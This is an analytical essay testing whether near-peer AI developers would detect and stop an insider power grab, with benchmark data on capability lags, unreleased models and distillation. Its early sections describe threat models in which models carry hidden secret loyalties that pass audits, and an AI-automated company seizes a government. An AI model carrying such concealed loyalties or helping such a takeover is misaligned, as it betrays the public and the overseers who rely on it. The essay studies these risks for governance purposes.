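# Rival AI Developers as a Check on a Power Grab by One Company's Insiders

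## What is the argument that rival AI developers check one another?

Frontier developers are the companies whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the group in 2026. A few people at each company decide how to train the models, who may use them before release and which projects get the computing power. Some researchers worry about a power grab by one of these insiders, who include executives and anyone else with unusual control over the company's models and computing power. A power grab here means an illegitimate attempt by a small group to gain control of a state or comparable power, openly or covertly.

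A common reply is that the leading AI company has near-peer rivals, developers whose best models trail its own by months rather than years, and that these rivals would obstruct a power grab by its insiders. A White House adviser, a technology investor and several AI researchers have each made some version of this argument. If it is right, commercial competition already provides a safeguard that would otherwise require new laws, audits and company rules.

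### How an insider might take power

The most detailed statement of the worry is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It begins with an old limit on rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and those people can refuse. AI that can do their jobs takes the limit away. The report names three risk factors:

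- AI workers loyal to one leader. A head of state, a general or a chief executive replaces people with AI systems that obey that leader alone, so nobody remains who might refuse an illegal order.
- Secret loyalties. Someone trains into a model a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The model passes for an ordinary product, finds its way into government or the armed forces, and acts for its hidden master when the moment comes.
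- Exclusive access. A few people alone have the use of the strongest capabilities, either because their company is far ahead or because they keep its best systems from everyone else, including their own staff.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three depend on AI that is much more advanced than the systems of that time and beats top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. The three also reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with an obedient AI research staff could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build the same loyalty into their successors.

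One of the report's scenarios describes how this might happen at a private company. The company automates its own research, then the rest of its business, and replaces all its employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture tiny drones, which neutralise key officials. The force need not be large. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other troops from intervening, though that evidence is about armies, not companies.

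However, Forethought attributes this kind of secret build-up to an executive with a near monopoly on AI capabilities. The scenario is less plausible without that monopoly, because a second company with equally good models might have sold the government its own drones, or worked out what the factories could make and warned somebody.

### The argument in six premises

Put as strongly as possible, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

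1. Several developers are close to the leader. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another.
2. They will stay close. Ideas leak, staff change employers, and a company that sells access to its models gives competitors something to study. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, adds that frontier AI has no natural monopoly.
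3. A lead of months is too small to overpower everyone else. Writers on AI call a lead that is large enough for this a decisive strategic advantage. The sceptic holds that no company will get one, because systems a few months older would still put up a good defence.
4. Rivals would notice an attempt. They understand the technology better than most outsiders, and they gain from exposing a competitor. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists both the expertise and the incentive among the checks that would weaken if Western AI development merged into one project.
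5. Rivals could stop it. With models about as good as the leader's, they could patch the vulnerabilities an attacker hoped to use, examine suspect systems and supply a threatened government with AI of its own.
6. Rivals would want to stop it. Whoever controls a state can tax, nationalise or close a competing company, so the heads of the other developers have more to lose than most people.

If all six hold, an insider who tried to take power would probably fail, and insiders who understood this would have a reason not to try.

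Each of the six premises is plausible on its own, but the conclusion follows only if they are true of the same rivals at the same time. This step usually gets too little care. Suppose one company sees the warning signs but has no means to act, while another has the means but doesn't know anything is wrong. Some rival would then notice and some rival could intervene, but nobody would. The two companies would have to talk, believe each other and agree on what to do, which is a further assumption.

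Insiders might also seize power even if sceptics are right that no company will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage means being able to overpower everyone else, which is a very high bar. An insider who wants to control a country needs control of only one government, and might get it from within. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues, about companies in general, that the scenario to worry about is a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, rather than by fighting a war against it.

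### Where the argument comes from

The argument grew out of an older debate, which was almost entirely about takeovers by AI systems rather than by people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had pictured a single project building a single AI, which would improve itself rapidly and leave the rest of the world behind. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) doubted this. He argued that a slightly worse version of an AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. That version would already transform the world, and its military capabilities would be almost as great. The better AI would therefore arrive in a world that already had systems nearly as capable.

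*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrases the conclusion people were drawing from this and notes that they often cited Christiano for it. In this paraphrase, which covers most of the six-premise argument, the front-runner never gets far ahead because competing projects trail it by only a little and can band together to offset its advantage.

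Kokotajlo described the view in order to argue against it, and put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more even if progress were gradual. Countries can join against a leader by refusing to trade, but Kokotajlo argued that pooling AI research is harder because so much of it comes from a few gifted people talking face to face. A coalition that did work would amount to one more project, and the few people at the top might gain the decisive advantage themselves. In the 2021 review, Kokotajlo withdrew the main argument about how leads grow. Kokotajlo also reported there that Christiano conceded a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but had doubts about smaller entities such as corporations.

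Neither writer was talking about a chief executive's ambitions. Kokotajlo said outright that he did not expect any human group to take over the world, and that his concern was an AI with aims of its own. The argument changes when applied to insiders, because an insider already has a legal identity, money, political contacts and a company that other people trust. An insider can therefore start from a stronger position than a rogue AI and do much of the work in the open.

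Versions of the idea also circulated among the people who built the AI companies. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message, sent before OpenAI was founded, in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that AI was probably impossible to stop and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". According to the account quoted in a 2023 blog post, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, the founders preferred many independent AI systems to a few large ones because the many would check one another, much as people band together against wrongdoers. This was Musk's reason for making the company's work open. The blogger asked a friend at OpenAI whether the source code could now be downloaded, and the friend laughed, which suggests it could not.

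Ten years after that email, a White House adviser made the same argument. In August 2025 David Sacks, who advised on AI and cryptocurrency, published a post that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks observed that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if one company's AI were improving itself and pulling far ahead. He wrote that five American companies were competing at the frontier, so no single entity held all the power. The post quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a "balance of power" among many combinations of people and AI. Axios wrote in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) that competing models were diffusing power.

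Sacks added that the race was dynamic and that this could change. Clustered scores are evidence that rivals are close now. They are much weaker evidence that rivals will still be close once AI systems do most of the research, and no evidence that a competitor would notice a plot or resist it. Altman does not treat the balance as settled either. The News International reported in *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) that one possibility he described was a company powerful enough to shut out everybody else.

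Naam makes a broader version of the argument in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), which contrasts a "singleton" world that relies on one superbly designed AI with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI and safety comes from resilience and mutual checks. Naam argues that plural societies have the better record, so anyone who thinks AI is an exception has to prove it. That is a fair point against handing all advanced AI to one project. It is less reassuring about the present, because a world with a handful of frontier developers still falls short of one in which almost everyone has the best models.

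### What people who share the worry concede

Some of the better evidence for the argument comes from a 2025 Forethought report that takes the danger of a power grab seriously. The report accepts the central principle that if everyone had access to the capabilities that help with a coup, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. It also says that developers of similar capability could deploy AI systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which would limit the harm from one company's secretly loyal models.

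Forethought's earlier note gives the reasons in more detail. Having several projects means there are more outsiders who could expose a secret loyalty, and more independent centres of power. Competition also pushes companies to sell good models widely, which makes the rest of society more capable. The note adds that a single project could adopt rules to imitate these effects, but it could drop them more easily because its commercial survival wouldn't depend on them. It concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good.

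Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a dominant AI project to Tolkien's ring, a source of power that nobody should trust themselves to hold. The essay argues that having three such projects instead of one would change a lot. Projects that compete for customers look more like an important industry and less like a ruler. Customers with a choice of suppliers can demand strong evidence that a model is not secretly loyal to its developer. If one project behaves badly, the others can punish it. Cotton-Barratt still worries that a few projects might collude, and considers even three to be a lot of centralisation.

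These concessions are narrower than they look. Forethought's principle concerns access for everyone, while the sceptic's premise concerns several companies being similarly capable. Three firms can have identical models while the public, the courts and the army have nothing comparable. Most of the reasons in the 2024 note also support only the claim that several projects are safer than one, which could be true even if several were not very safe. The 2025 report holds that a serious risk remains even with multiple similarly capable companies.

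### Making an attempt fail and discouraging one

People who make the argument often conflate two claims. The first is that rivals will prevent a power grab by making an insider's attempt fail. The second is that the existence of rivals will deter insiders from trying. Either claim can be true without the other, because a reckless insider may try anyway and lose, while a cautious one may be deterred by rivals who would have done nothing.

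Rivals can prevent a power grab only if all six premises are true when it is attempted, whereas deterrence works through the insider's beliefs. If the insider thinks that rivals are close, watchful, able and willing to act, it matters little whether they are. But an insider who expects to go unnoticed has little to fear from even the strongest rivals, so deterrence depends heavily on the belief that rivals would notice.

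A little arithmetic brings out what else deterrence requires. Let *V* be how much the insider values success, *C* the cost to the insider of failure, and *p* the insider's own estimate of the chance of success. A calculating insider tries when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*).

If an insider would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, they need better than even odds to justify an attempt. If the gain is nine times the loss, any chance above 10% is enough, and if they would lose nothing by failing, any chance at all is enough. Deterrence therefore depends on somebody punishing failed attempts, which is not one of the six premises. A rival that quietly patches a hole prevents one attempt but does not discourage others.

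Close competitors lower a power grab's chance of success, but they may also give an insider a motive to strike first. Suppose the insider believes that someone at another company will seize power if nobody else does, and let *L* be the expected loss from not acting. The threshold falls to (*C* − *L*) / (*V* + *C*). With *V* and *C* both at 10 and *L* at 4, the insider acts at a 30% chance of success instead of 50%. Altman's wish for someone other than Google to build AI first shows how readily distrust of a rival becomes a reason to act, although it was not about seizing a government.

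Forethought's report makes a better argument for deterrence. It suggests that many people who might seize power are probably opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy opening. A modest obstacle does much to deter them, even if a determined plotter could remove it. Cotton-Barratt describes a similar but slower effect, in which people who depend on others of similar power tend to absorb decent motives from the pressure to behave well, and lose them when the pressure stops. Both points are plausible, but they apply least to the determined insider, who is the one prevention has to deal with.

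### How strong a chain of six premises can be

An argument that needs all of its premises is at most as probable as the least probable one, and usually less. Six independent premises with a 90% chance each have about a 53% chance of all being true, and at 80% each the chance is about 26%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the premises here are not independent, but they show how an argument made of reasonable-sounding steps can be about as likely to fail as to hold.

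Having several rivals can strengthen such an argument, because only one of them needs to raise the alarm. If each of four rivals had a 50% chance of noticing a plot, independently of the others, the chance that at least one noticed would be about 94%. The benefit shrinks if the rivals share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the whole plot takes place inside the leader's own systems, where no rival can look. The chance that at least one notices then drops to about 56%, and adding more rivals can't raise it above 60%.

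The premises can also support each other. Early warning gives rivals time to make up for weaker models, and rivals that are almost level can still respond if they notice late. But if rivals fall far behind, the premises that they would notice a power grab and could stop it are likely to fail too. A company that is well ahead can overpower more opponents. It can also hide more from them because, as Forethought notes, auditors with weaker AI may be unable to find loyalties that stronger AI has concealed.

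## How close are the other developers to the leader?

Two measures describe how far one developer is behind another. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is the difference between what their models can do at the same moment. A rival trying to stop a power grab would have to use the models it had that day, so the capability gap matters at least as much as the lag. People who expect rivals to prevent a power grab usually quote the lag, because "three months behind" is easy to picture.

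Nobody can observe how long a follower will take to match the leader's current level until that happens, so researchers instead measure how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current score. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which passed several of the same marks, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses this pair to illustrate a lag of 4.3 months. DeepSeek would need the same time to match whatever OpenAI had by January only if it kept repeating OpenAI's progress at OpenAI's speed.

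### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is a poor yardstick over several years, because models end up getting nearly everything right and the test stops separating them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges many tests into one score. It assumes that a model's result on a test depends on the model's capability *C*, the test's difficulty *D*, and a slope *s* that sets how steeply results rise around that difficulty:

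expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as results from enough other models link those tests. A model needs at least four test results to get a capability score.

The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures, meaning the length of task a model can finish about half the time. If that still holds, a model that is 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long, since 2^(8/5) is about 3.

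Scores also change after publication, because Epoch refits the index whenever new results come in. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee gave it 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October their scores were 169 and 166. Epoch has also changed its statistical method to one with better-justified estimates of uncertainty, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

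### The companies that keep their weights private

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch gave it a record score of 174 in its 11 November newsletter. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's office and found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

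Anthropic and OpenAI had been alternating in first place by small margins for months. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June, by 161 points to 160, giving Anthropic the lead for the first time since 2024. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169.

Which company leads depends on the test. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI but trailed it by three points on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks but thought it was bad at software engineering. An insider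 at either company could expect the other to have a public model that was about as good, with different strengths.

Google is a little further back. It released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, and Mantell and Stewart scored it at 166, level with Fable 5.1 and three points below the highest score. They said this was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Fable 5.1 had come out on 1 September, so Google was six weeks behind when it released Argon. Fable 5.2 arrived four weeks later, and Argon was then 8 points behind. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Kan and colleagues judged an impressive improvement but still overrated. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it only slightly more intelligent than Gemini 4 Carbon, an earlier version.

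Meta's distance from the leader has varied. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored about 134 in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. A year later, in April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155, compared with 158 for the best model at the time. The first models at Muse Spark's level had come out only two months earlier. Meta seems to have fallen further behind since then. In November, its newer Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's own index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2, though Artificial Analysis did not score the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

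The evidence on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is thin. Grok 4 was level with the best models on the ECI in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out. A more recent version, Grok 4.7, passed 5% of attempts on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 10.8%, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 3.2%. Because the test is so narrow, its ranking of xAI and Meta above OpenAI and Google is weak evidence of how the companies compare overall.

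This evidence supports Cotra's description of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as a few months apart, at least for released models. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more like days or weeks. There is less support for David Sacks's count, in August 2025, of five American companies at the frontier. If he included Meta, it was 16 points behind at the time.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

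Researchers have measured the lag most carefully for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That lag is an upper limit on the leader's advantage, because whatever happens to the other companies, the leader's nearest competitor is no further behind than the best open-weight model.

Epoch AI measured this lag on the ECI in October 2025, using models released since January 2023, and a second Epoch AI study covered January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, written by people who run their own benchmark, combines 17 tests. Two studies measure the lag in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The most recent figures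 come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, which uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale.

| Source | Date | Follower and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models, ECI | 3.5 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
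| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Open-weight models, 9 public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Open-weight models, 8 private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
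| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general index | 177 days |

Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private tests, and the lag was nearly twice as long on the private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by failing to filter them out, or keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. They can't do this with private tests. Epoch also cites evidence that open-weight developers train on or tune to public tests more than closed developers do.

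The private figure may overstate the lag for two reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also paid for one of the private tests, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. But *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag on real work is even longer than the private figure, because the big closed companies learn from more paying customers. The private tests probably deserve more weight here than the public ones, because resisting a coup would involve problems that models haven't seen in published tests.

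The gap also depends on the kind of task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer trials in which a model must break into a simulated company network alone. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats these trials as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lacked persistence. Still, a power grab would look more like the long trials than the short problems. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight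 model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, can look close to the leader or distant from it, depending on whether we measure how soon it reached a given ability or how it scores against other models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that it was strong at building complete cyberattack tools unaided. Five months earlier Anthropic, where they work, had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could do so. On Epoch's cyber scale GLM-5.3 scored 160, which is above GPT-5.4 from March but below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview from April, at 162 and 165. By then Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at 171. So Mythos Preview was still better than GLM-5.3 at cyber tasks, and the newest closed models were much better. Mantell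 and Stewart warn that some of these cyber scores come from only a few tests.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights came out. By 3 December Raschka put the lag at 93 days, although neither Kimi nor the model it had matched had changed. A lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. Companies like to quote figures for the day of release, when the lag is shortest, while Epoch's May study averaged the lag over every day in the period.

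It also makes a difference who the follower is. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models, but it was three months behind Kimi.

The trend is unclear. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the lag has grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests. Raschka's release-day lags go up and down: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Ergo and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all models against one fixed set is a mistake. Past lags also do not reveal the causes that will determine whether followers can keep up.

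### Why 8 points came out as four months

The May 2026 figures look inconsistent. By Epoch's estimate, the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace a gap of 8 points should take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

to close, yet Epoch reported a lag of four.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Its analysts recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results to see how much the scores might vary by chance. They counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of these versions, so a model that is probably worse can qualify. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

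Treating small score differences as ties can halve the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first leading model with a higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. A strict count therefore makes the lag five months. But the error margins on these scores run to several points in each direction. If a deficit of about two points counts as a tie, Kimi K2.6 has matched both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7 in December. The first clearly better models are then those of 5 February, and the lag drops to two and a half months.

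The remaining one-month difference, between six and seven months, is within the uncertainty. Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to more than nine months at 14 points a year. The October 2025 study's 7-point gap would also convert to a longer lag, six months, than the 3.5 months it reported, again because it counted statistical ties as catching up. For instance, it treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught GPT-4, which scored 126.

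So the newest leading model that an open-weight model might plausibly match is four months old. If a rival must actually be as good as its opponent, six or seven months is a fairer reading of the same data.

The number of months that a gap in points represents isn't fixed either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Before then, at about half the pace that followed, 8 points would have been worth 14 months. The top score rose from 161 in June 2026 to 174 in November, which is about 31 points a year if taken at face value and perhaps 25 if refitting added two or three points. At 25 points a year, a four-month lag amounts to about 8 points, compared with fewer than 5 at the older pace. Followers can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows.

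### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every figure so far compares released models. An insider planning a power grab would use the company's best model, released or not, and a rival trying to resist would use its own best model. The internal gap is the difference between the models a developer uses internally and those it has released, and nobody outside the developer can measure it directly. Epoch and Raschka mention unreleased models as a limitation of their results.

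A large internal gap does not automatically spoil the comparison, because rivals have unreleased models too. Let *R* be the lag between two companies' released models, and let *g* and *h* be the leader's and the follower's internal gaps, all in months. The lag between their best models is then

*R* + *g* − *h*.

If both companies hold models back for the same length of time before release, the lag between their public models is the true lag. If their public models are two months apart, but the leader holds models back for four months and the follower for only one, the true lag is five months. Anyone who has only the public models, including most governments, has no unreleased models to offset the leader's, so the full time the leader holds models back counts toward their lag.

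Some of the evidence that *g* is large comes from inside the companies. Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the strongest of these can be released safely. The internal gap is therefore probably more than a few weeks of final testing, although "far more powerful" isn't a measurement of its size.

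*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Sottiaux wrote that productivity rose so much that the company moved some plans forward by six months. That figure describes a change in product schedule, not the distance between models, and a manager has reasons to praise the product. But his account is at least a direct report that staff could do things with the unreleased model that competitors, who had to wait for it, could not.

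There seems to be no published outside estimate of the internal gap in weeks or months, but release dates give a rough minimum for OpenAI. On 8 September 2026, just after Astra became generally available, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI then released nothing that scored above Astra on the ECI until GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the September model was better in general and not only at mathematics, OpenAI had a stronger model than its customers for at least nine weeks. The true figure would be longer because staff must have used the model before the announcement to get the proof, and longer still if the model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

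For Google, the dates give a much lower minimum of 13 days. Selected partners had Gemini 4 Argon that long before the public did, and Google's own staff must have had it earlier. Neither figure is an estimate of the usual internal gap. However, nine weeks is already longer than the six weeks by which Google trailed Anthropic in public, so the internal gap, which is unmeasured, could easily be the largest term in the sum.

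In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the internal gap to grow because the drawbacks of releasing a model are increasing for the leading company while the benefits shrink. Selling a model takes effort away from research, since the company has to build misuse filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, get legal approval, and train the model for jobs like slide design that its own researchers don't need. New models may also become unpopular as they replace more workers, and a company could avoid the backlash by using them only in-house. Patel also thinks the company would earn far more in the long run from reaching superintelligence first than from selling a little more of what it has now. Even if the delay before release stayed the same, faster progress would widen the difference in capability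 between internal and released models.

Liberty raises the possibility that each unreleased model helps the leader build the next one before competitors have caught up with the last. Releasing a model would then not close the gap, because the leader would already have a newer one. Competitors can buy access to the leader's public model, as Meta reportedly does on a large scale with Claude, but they would be getting the older generation.

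The release record does not yet show companies holding models back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months, and Artificial Analysis described Google as accelerating its releases. Companies still need customers, and unreleased models bring in no revenue. But frequent releases would also be expected if the unreleased models were improving just as fast, so they are weak evidence that the internal gap is small.

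Anthropic has now changed its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that Patel was answering, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If the leading company stops releasing models while its competitors continue, they will appear to catch up on public scores, even if they are no closer to the models it uses internally. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which could narrow the actual gap.

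## Will several developers stay near the front?

Developers that are close to the leader today will stay close only if the ways they caught up keep working. A follower can copy the leader's methods, hire its staff, train on its models' outputs, steal from it or buy the same chips. The leader controls some of these routes, and an insider planning a power grab could block them.

### Copying, hiring and stealing

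Cloutier and colleagues describe the history of language models since 2022 as a repeating cycle in which one company makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the model that began the "reasoning" era, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of AI agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are thin evidence for that trend, and the result depends on which model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, by which time the leading companies had advanced further.

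Followers can be quick because the leader has already shown that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had a system that scored about 80% where AlphaFold scored 90%, although DeepMind had published only an outline of the design. Several companies also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed two weeks.

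Even a follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would still have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Leaders also copy followers, especially followers that publish their methods and weights. Copying therefore does more to keep a follower from falling further behind than to help it catch up.

Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told senators that a company's secret methods may amount to a few sentences, which researchers often carry from one employer to the next (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). This should help the richest companies keep level with one another. It should help poorer ones less, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what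 DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Developers may overestimate how much their private techniques matter at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the progress of language models into computing power, shared techniques and techniques that one developer keeps to itself. The private techniques made a real difference, but mostly in small, efficient models, while computing power counted for more at the frontier. If that is right, a rival with enough chips can stay close to the leader without knowing its private techniques, and knowing them all would not make up for a lack of chips.

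A developer that has fallen behind could catch up overnight by stealing a leading company's most valuable secret, its model weights. These are the trained parameters, which for a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but not the research team or the months of training that produced it. Toner lists a hacker who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about chips, and a breach in April 2026 at Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. None of these cases involved the weights of a leading model. Theft is also an unreliable basis for the sceptic's case, because better security would prevent it.

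### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends the leader's model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

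In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic gave much larger numbers in a June letter to two senators, covered in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), and in a September report, covered in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

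| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

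Anthropic's rivals have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's commerce ministry called the American government's accusations "groundless and legally unsound".

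The counts come from companies with an interest in the dispute, and nobody outside has verified them. However, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for restricted access to chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs*, 2026).

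Distillation happens on a large scale, but how much it helps is harder to establish. CyberScoop reported that three American security agencies inferred from the scale that it was a critical part of China's AI policy. But the number of exchanges measures only effort, and researchers who train models mostly think the effect is smaller. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from leading models give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. Toner also doubted that distillation was the main reason Chinese developers could follow so quickly.

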